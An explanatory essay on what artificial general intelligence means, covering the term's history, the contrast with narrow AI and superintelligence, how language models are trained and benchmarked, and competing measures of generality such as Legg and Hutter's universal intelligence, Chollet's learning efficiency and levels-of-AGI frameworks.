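# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: what would count as a machine surpassing its makers

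## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: the terms and their history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and learning. Several companies say they aim to build it, though people dispute what would count. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and cannot carry that skill to others. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system far better than people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

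A chess program is the textbook case of narrow AI. The classic kind searches ahead from the current position, generating every legal move, then every reply, then the replies to those. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula that counts pieces and weighs factors such as king safety, then plays the move with the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. The best chess programs beat any human player, but their skill doesn't help with anything else. The same program cannot play draughts, because its move generator and scoring formula apply only to chess.

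A protein-structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is narrow in the same way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and knowing the shape helps biologists work out what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids and outputs a predicted position for each atom. Its engineers trained it on shapes that laboratories had already determined, rather than writing down rules of folding. A system can therefore be narrow even if it learns from data and does something no unaided person can do.

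Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to grouping chess engines, protein predictors, translation software and chatbots under one name. Bender argues that these are unrelated technologies, and that the shared label helps to sell them by suggesting that a single technology does all these things. This seems a fair complaint about the label. It also helps explain the word "general", since AGI would be one system that really did do all these things.

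### The old aim and its bad reputation

The ambition to build general AI is as old as the field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal he wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people can describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

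Early attempts to build general AI fell short, and two of them give some idea why. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller goals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, but Pennachin and Goertzel argue in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that these are not really general problems, since solving them involved no learning. Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, had a large staff enter common sense into a database as statements of formal logic. The database was useful, but in their view it captured only a small part of what a mind needs.

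Most researchers turned to narrower problems, where they could show results. By the early 2000s, Pennachin and Goertzel write, colleagues treated work on general intelligence like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. The summary of *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) opens with a criticism of narrow AI from Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, who said the field had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

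One reasonable argument for building specialised systems was that the solutions to enough small problems could be combined into a mind. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed that this was partly true, but objected that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation often differs from the best way to build it as part of a whole, so the pieces would not fit together afterwards. They thought a system that combined several approaches within one design had an excellent chance of success. They also allowed that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in their book. This was sensible, because the systems now at the centre of the debate began with training on a single task, predicting text.

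### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is much newer than the aim. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They could learn general knowledge and reason from it, and people could use them "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. For Gubrud, such systems had to be able to replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be "conscious".

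Gubrud also argued that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is ... probably to surpass human capability." A computer that reasoned as well as a human would not get tired, and it would have direct access to fast calculation and stores of facts. Its owners could also copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education.

Hardly anyone noticed the phrase. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that its working title was "Real AI", which was bound to annoy researchers whose work it excluded. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg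 co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so".

According to Goertzel, Legg supplied the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A 2007 book defined it. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the definition covered systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could deal with many kinds of complex problem in many settings and learn to handle others "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

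The book's definition is based on learning and self-direction and sets no level of skill, whereas Gubrud's test is whether the machine can take a person's place at work. A machine as intelligent as a bright ten-year-old might satisfy the book's definition but fail Gubrud's test, because it could not be trusted with a job such as planning a battle. A system that could run any factory but had no understanding of itself would meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's. The founders of the field accepted this sort of disagreement. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field was there to study.

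The new term was partly meant to attract recruits. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel admits to wanting money and collaborators for "real AI" projects, especially his own. The name also gave scattered researchers a shared label. At the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, Goertzel found that many AI researchers had kept such ambitions secret to protect their reputations. A yearly conference followed from 2008. The word "general" also recalled the g factor in psychology, a statistical measure based on the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Goertzel never loved the term, and points out that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Human intelligence isn't either. Pennachin and Goertzel note that people are quick at reading faces and social situations but slow at abstract probability.

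### Strong AI is a claim about minds

The futurist Ray Kurzweil called much the same goal "strong AI", but Goertzel objected to the term for two reasons. It implied that a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was "weak", which he thought needlessly insulting, and the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning.

Searle distinguished weak AI from strong AI in 1980. Weak AI, in his sense, is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program actually has a mind and literally understands things. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook. Slips of paper with Chinese characters come in, and the person looks up the shapes in the rulebook to work out which characters to pass back.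 The answers look fluent to a Chinese speaker outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer also only handles symbols by rule, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. The best-known reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

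Philosophers have not settled whether a machine could understand anything, but most definitions of AGI do not depend on the answer. Even if Searle is right, a machine with no understanding in his sense could still do every job in Gubrud's mines and factories. People do confuse the question of understanding with the question of ability, partly because of how the field's pioneers wrote. Pennachin and Goertzel, for example, describe an AGI as having "thoughts, worries, feelings". But a claim that a system is an AGI is normally a claim about what it can do, and evidence of its abilities does not settle whether it is conscious.

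### Superintelligence

Researchers who expected AGI also expected superintelligence to follow it. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Nothing suggests that evolution happened to reach the maximum possible intelligence with humans.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and performance is how well it does each one. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A superintelligence would have to rank high on both scales, so a program that beats everybody at chess is not one. In everyday talk, people have come to confuse the two scales. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or a soul.

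At the end of September 2026, President Trump added to the confusion over these terms by ordering US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from an existing statute. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, including a chess program. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The technology industry still uses "superintelligence", usually one word, to mean an intellect beyond human abilities.

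### How a modern model is made

The programmer of a classic chess program can point to the line of code that makes a queen worth nine pawns, but because of how large language models are made, nobody can do the equivalent for these systems, which are behind today's chatbots.

Developers begin by writing a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer initially sets these numbers at random, so the first predictions are useless.

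Then comes training. The makers collect an enormous body of text and write a procedure that runs through it. At each point the network produces its probabilities, and the procedure compares them with the word that really came next. If the network gave that word probability p, the penalty is −log p, using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.2 costs about 1.6, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and certainty costs nothing. The procedure next calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and by how much. It shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it:

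new value = old value − step size × slope of the penalty

Repeated over trillions of words, these small shifts turn random numbers into a model that writes fluent prose. The model also learns about many other things, because knowing some chemistry or law makes it easier to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook or a legal judgment. In further training, the makers reward useful answers, correct solutions and successful actions, such as repairing a faulty program. This training uses similar arithmetic but a different measure of success.

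People choose the shape of the network, the training text, the penalty and the rewards, but the training procedure sets the huge number of values that make up the finished model. Its makers learn much of what it can do by testing it, as everyone else does.

### Benchmarks, percentiles and test setups

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams, and they can fail in similar ways. If the questions leak into the training text, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect memory, so researchers try to keep some questions private. A model that passes the bar exam may still be a poor lawyer, because a client's problem is seldom a tidy question with a known answer.

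A raw score is also of little use for comparing a machine with people, so researchers often use a percentile, the share of a human group that the system outperforms. If 1,000 people take a test and the system beats 900 of them, it is at the 90th percentile. At the 50th, it matches the median person. The percentile depends on who is in the group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. On a mathematics test, the same score could fall from the 90th percentile to the 5th if the group were 1,000 professional mathematicians instead.

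The score also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its instructions, tools and memory. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

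Burnell and colleagues would measure a model's real ability by testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

Even a very precise score does not settle what generality is, or how anyone would recognise it in a system that does some things brilliantly and others badly. It also does not settle what it would mean for a machine to surpass the people who built it, given that a calculator already outdoes its designers at arithmetic, or whether that would happen at a particular moment or gradually over many years.

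## What makes a system general rather than narrow

Few people dispute that a pocket calculator is narrow and a person is general, but the cases in between are harder to classify. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and became superhuman at all three. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could continue a story, answer a few trivia questions and translate a little French, but it did all of these rather badly. Which system is more general depends on the measure. Researchers have proposed at least four: the number of tasks a system can do, its average success over every task a computer could set, how efficiently it learns new skills, and the extent to which abilities rise and fall together.

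### Counting tasks

One way to compare how general systems are is to list tasks, choose a pass mark and count the passes, but the ranking can change with the pass mark. A calculator passes at arithmetic, AlphaZero at three board games, and a person at most of the tasks people usually list. If the pass mark is "better than chance", GPT-2 passes at a great many tasks and looks far more general than AlphaZero. But GPT-2 probably passes at none if the pass mark is professional competence, while AlphaZero still passes at three.

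The number of tasks a system can do also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Multiplying seven by eight and multiplying seven by nine could be one task or two, and if they are two, a calculator does billions of tasks. Nobody would call that generality, but only because people already have a view about which differences between tasks matter. A count also cannot distinguish between a system that learns and a collection of a thousand programs, each written by an engineer for one job.

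Counting works tolerably well when everyone accepts the list. The trouble is getting them to accept it.

### Average success over every computable task

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of tasks by including every possible one. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

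They describe any task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a reward only if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and do better. An agent's score is

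Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

where the symbols have these meanings:

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Because the rewards fix the goal, an environment is also a task.
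- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- Σ means "add up".

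The term 2^(−K(μ)) is therefore a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose only two environments existed, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 5. Their weights would be 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125, and three agents might score as follows.

| Agent | Reward on the 3-bit task | Reward on the 5-bit task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
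| Perfect at the complex task only | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Perfect at the simple task only | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The agent that can do only the simple task scores highest, which is odd for a measure of generality. The ranking comes entirely from the weighting, since all three agents would tie at 0.5 if both tasks had a weight of one half.

Legg and Hutter had to use unequal weights, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. They gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward a preference for simplicity. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

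Because the sum includes infinitely many environments, and a single task can never contribute more than its own small weight, a specialist is much less likely to get the highest score. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which earns a high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere. They compare it with a very crude learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action a tenth of the time. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a vast number of environments. A trained AlphaZero network would presumably score about as poorly as Deep Blue, and a calculator no better. GPT-2 might pick up some simple patterns, but nobody has a score for it or for people. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human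 senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

These figures are missing because nobody can compute the measure. To find K(μ), one would have to check whether any program shorter than the best description found so far describes the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A shorter description might always turn up among the programs still running. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found that building such a test was far from straightforward.

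Rankings also depend on the choice of reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. The difference can't exceed the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, but in the toy case two bits are enough to change the ranking. The two specialists would swap places on a machine where the 3-bit task took 5 bits and the 5-bit task took 3. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple reference machines.

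Critics also doubt that this is the right average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. A few lines of code can describe a number puzzle that no one cares about, whereas a realistic description of treating a patient would be enormous, so the puzzle gets vastly more weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge a related complaint in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant one for building useful systems in this world. They use the score as a guide to thinking rather than as a test.

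They also point out that the measure suits a system that is still learning better than one that is already trained. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, starts with no experience and learns as it goes, so the fair comparison would be with a language model's design and training procedure, not with the trained model.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the distinction between a learner and its products central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing in the knowledge by hand, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data.

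Chollet describes a simple program to show how little intelligence the second way requires. The program stores every situation it has met together with a suitable response. In a new situation, it copies the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, because it would have stored something close to every possible situation. It would still be useless for anything unlike its data. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 resembled this program more than their makers admitted. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. But within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

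In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to many other things. But a machine may have reached the same strength using methods that don't work for anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new situations are from the practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. Suppose two learners with the same starting knowledge take up an unfamiliar card game. By Chollet's definition, a learner that plays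 decently after twenty hands is more intelligent than one that needs two million.

A calculator learns nothing and scores zero. AlphaZero's score depends on whether one assesses the trained network or the training procedure. The trained chess network is a product of learning, and Chollet would give it no more credit than the paper a proof is written on. The training procedure does learn, and it mastered three games with little built-in knowledge beyond their rules, but only after playing tens of millions of games. A person gets good at chess with a tiny fraction of that practice. People do have a head start, since they seem to be born with basic assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space. Chollet thinks this inheritance is modest, because evolution can encode only a limited amount of knowledge in genes. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3,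 to rely on those assumptions and on no learned knowledge.

Language models learn inefficiently if one counts everything they read in training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet learn and reason better. A defender of language models could instead count only what they learn after training. Modern models often pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, and perhaps their training is more like evolution than like schooling. But this doesn't help much on Chollet's accounting, because the enormous amount a model absorbed in training then counts as prior knowledge.

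Other people doubt that "intelligence" means efficiency. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole concept. Legg and Hutter had earlier objected to including computing resources in the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure does reward fast learning from data, however, so on that point their view is closer to Chollet's than it first appears.

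Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and its usefulness depends on the question. A hospital that wants a machine to read X-rays has little reason to care how the machine acquired that skill. But efficiency at learning matters a great deal if the hospital wants to know how the machine will handle a disease nobody has seen before.

### Abilities that rise and fall together

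Psychologists had their own meaning for "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did. Charles Spearman proposed the g factor in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on quite different ones.

Statisticians can measure such a factor with principal component analysis. They put all the scores on a common scale and find the weighted sum that captures the most variation between test-takers. With five tests, that sum would capture 100% of the variation if the scores were perfectly correlated and 20% if they were completely uncorrelated. For people, the figure is typically 40 to 60%.

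In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied the method to language models. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, but 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

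Part of that figure comes from progress over time. Newer models tend to do better than older ones on every test, so scores rise together whatever the cause. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share dropped to 77%, which is still high. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, had earlier estimated the share at about 66% in an analysis of 591 models.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, leaving out graduate science, one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. That share fell to 80% among seven models released over the next six months, and to 64% among later models. Krakauer thinks this happened because the laboratories had all taken the same approach, training bigger networks on more text, and then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

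This is plausible, but the 64% comes from only four models, too few for Krakauer's significance test. When he adds the models one by one to a pool, the share never falls below 90%. The drop could also come from noise, which weakens correlations. Once most models score close to full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly noise.

Krakauer then subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to a common factor, the remainders must roughly cancel out, which alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. Competition mathematics and graduate science remain positively correlated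 after the subtraction (0.59), as do school arithmetic and programming (0.53), and these pairings are more interesting than the average.

A bigger limitation is that a correlation describes a population, not a single system. One calculator has no general factor, but a drawer full of calculators, some with fresh batteries and some with failing ones, might show an almost perfect one across a set of arithmetic tests, even though each calculator is narrow. The same goes for a series of AlphaZero versions tested on three board games. GPT-2's scores in Krakauer's data are meaningful here only in relation to other models' scores, just as a person's g is defined relative to other people.

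A general factor also does not have to be a single mechanism in the brain or the network. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. People who sprint well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a set of athletic tests would yield a general factor too, though no single organ is responsible. In language models, abilities might be correlated because they share a way of working things out, or merely because developers train the models on much the same text.

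### The argument that generality arrived with language

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They conceded that these models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

Agüera y Arcas argued in his interview with Musser that a language model is more general than a chess engine, even though its makers first train it on the single task of predicting text. A model has to learn about the world to predict text well, and people can put an enormous range of tasks into words, so the set of things they can ask it to do is open-ended. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it makes everything else possible. Where a model is weak, it can pass the work to another program, such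 as a calculator.

Evidence from human brains seems to count against this. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so language can't be what makes people general. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. His argument can withstand the objection even without that reply, because he claims that mastering language is enough for generality in these models, and the patients show only that a person can keep other abilities without it. A system with fluent language and few other abilities would be stronger evidence against him, and sceptics saw the models of 2023 in roughly that way.

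One of those sceptics was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) compared the essay to earlier cases of misplaced optimism, including a belief attributed to Minsky in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That record is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show where the argument from language goes wrong.

The argument from language seems weakest in its step from being able to attempt a task to being able to do it. GPT-2 would produce some text in reply to any question. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and performance as separate scales, so he can say that GPT-2 was general but performed badly. But if a system does no better than chance at a task, it is hard to see why the task should count towards its range. The argument still needs a minimum standard of performance, and generality arrived years earlier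 by a low standard than by a high one. It also has little bearing on skills that people can't easily put into words, such as riding a bicycle.

### The argument that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised. Chollet does not want to abandon the term, but he gives some of the best evidence that human intelligence is specialised. People shown a map with a few towns on it can quickly find something close to the shortest round trip. When asked for the longest round trip, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest town. People are good at fitting flat shapes together, slower with solid ones, and unable to do it in four dimensions. They rarely notice how specialised they are, partly because intelligence tests include only tasks that people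 can do.

One problem-solving method can be better than another overall when some problems count for more than others, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. The No Free Lunch theorem does not rule this out, because it gives every possible problem the same weight. It shows that all methods do equally well on average under that weighting, so any method that is better than another on some problems must be worse on others. But most of those possible problems have no pattern, and the world people live in is full of patterns.

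Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that claims about AGI have no definite meaning until somebody specifies a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power and time the system may use. To prove that generality depends on the mix of tasks, Majumdar takes an agent that does one task well and another badly. It passes a test containing only the first task and fails a test containing only the second. That is true, but the result of any examination depends on its questions in the same way. The proof supports asking people to say which tasks they mean, but it does not show that a broad and stable mix of tasks is impossible to find.

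Majumdar's abstract makes the stronger claim that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as an AGI. The theorem guarantees this only for changes larger than the failure rate the test allows. Suppose a test allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. If the examiners replace 2% of the test with a task the system can never do, its failure rate rises to about 3%, and it still passes. Only a system already close to the limit is as fragile as the abstract suggests. The proof of a further theorem, which is meant to rule out universal robustness, works only if the test allows no failures.

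The simplest reply to LeCun is that "general" usually means broad rather than universal. Human abilities evolved for a fairly small range of problems, yet people also use them for algebra and the piano. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general over the range of things that matter to people, and that an artificial system can match or exceed it over that range, but that absolute generality does not exist. On this view, the term remains usable even though LeCun is partly right.

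### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Most of these researchers treat generality as a matter of degree. Chollet says that general intelligence is not something a system simply has or lacks. Genewein and colleagues place machines on a continuum and see no need for an exact threshold for AGI. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel compare AI agents on four dimensions, autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and they also divide generality into several grades.

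Generality may be a yes-or-no property, and the best support for this view comes from computers. Even a cheap general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, while a pocket calculator can't run a chess program however long its owner waits. This is a difference in kind, which adding more buttons to the calculator would not gradually close. The argument from language suggests a similar jump, from systems that accept a fixed set of tasks to systems that accept any task people can describe.

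That jump may well be real, but it is in the range of tasks a system can attempt. How many it does well, and how quickly it learns the rest, still vary by degrees. Someone who needs a yes-or-no answer, perhaps for a law or a contract, can choose a threshold, much as legislators set the age at which people become adults. Because the threshold is a choice, people can reasonably ask who made it and why.

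Even if generality comes in degrees, systems may not fit on a single scale. One system is clearly more general than another if it can do everything the other can and more. Neither AlphaZero nor GPT-2 is more general in this sense, since GPT-2 could not play chess well and AlphaZero can't translate French. To rank them, someone has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

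## Definitions that compare the machine with a person

Most definitions of AGI call a machine general if it can do what a person can do, but this standard is hard to apply. Suppose a machine drafts contracts better than nine lawyers in ten, but can't tell from a photograph whether a sofa will fit through a door. To decide whether it has reached "human level", someone has to choose which people to compare it with, which tasks to include, and whether it must manage all of them or only most. They also have to decide whether skill with contracts can make up for the failure with the sofa.

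Whether a machine counts as better than people at a task can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. The median adult can't translate Portuguese into Danish at all, so a basic phrasebook app would beat most people at it, but the median professional translator is much harder to beat.

Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is only a sociological comparison and cannot define anything, partly because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. This is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but a researcher can specify the people and conditions being compared, though that specification will still be one choice among several. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares five families of AGI measurement, finds that none is best on every criterion, and concludes that more evidence about what machines can do won't settle the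 dispute until people agree on what to measure.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates every system on performance and generality, and measures performance against people. The group worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg. The paper's examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
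|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
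| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none (this would be ASI) |

From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This solves the problem of the phrasebook app, but it makes the standard much harder to meet than it looks. A "Competent AGI" has to reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, so it would translate as well as the median translator, program as well as the median programmer and keep accounts as well as the median accountant, which no single person can do. Yet Morris and colleagues think this level is the best match for many existing ideas of AGI.

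A lot depends on how much skill makes someone "skilled", and the paper is not entirely consistent about this. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the table's standard for Expert is the 90th percentile of people who can draw.

The word "most" is also loose. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. Two laboratories could agree that a system reached the median on 800 of 1,000 tasks and still disagree about whether it was a Competent AGI. No one could list every relevant task either, so the group wants a benchmark to which testers keep adding new ones.

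"Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, although it says that physical skills would make a system more general. It requires the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. A system can qualify however it works inside and whether or not it is in use. A machine that could do an accountant's work would count even if the law reserved that work for people. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to use a very capable system as a mere tool.

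### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the machine with a well-educated adult. It counts a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that adult's. The comparison is with one person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people, which rules out an imagined person who is a translator, programmer and accountant at once.

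Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of tasks from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many mental tests and grouping the tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth ten points each, so a perfect score is 100%.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
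|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for working out a rule from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unexplained feedback. One question about beliefs is whether a shopper who picks up a tube of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside have gone mouldy. GPT-5 lost two points on working out rules and one on adaptation. Neither model scored any points for memory storage, where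 a tester might ask the system to recall a shopping list from earlier in the day or the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score therefore describes a system from the summer of 2025 and doesn't measure AI at the end of 2026.

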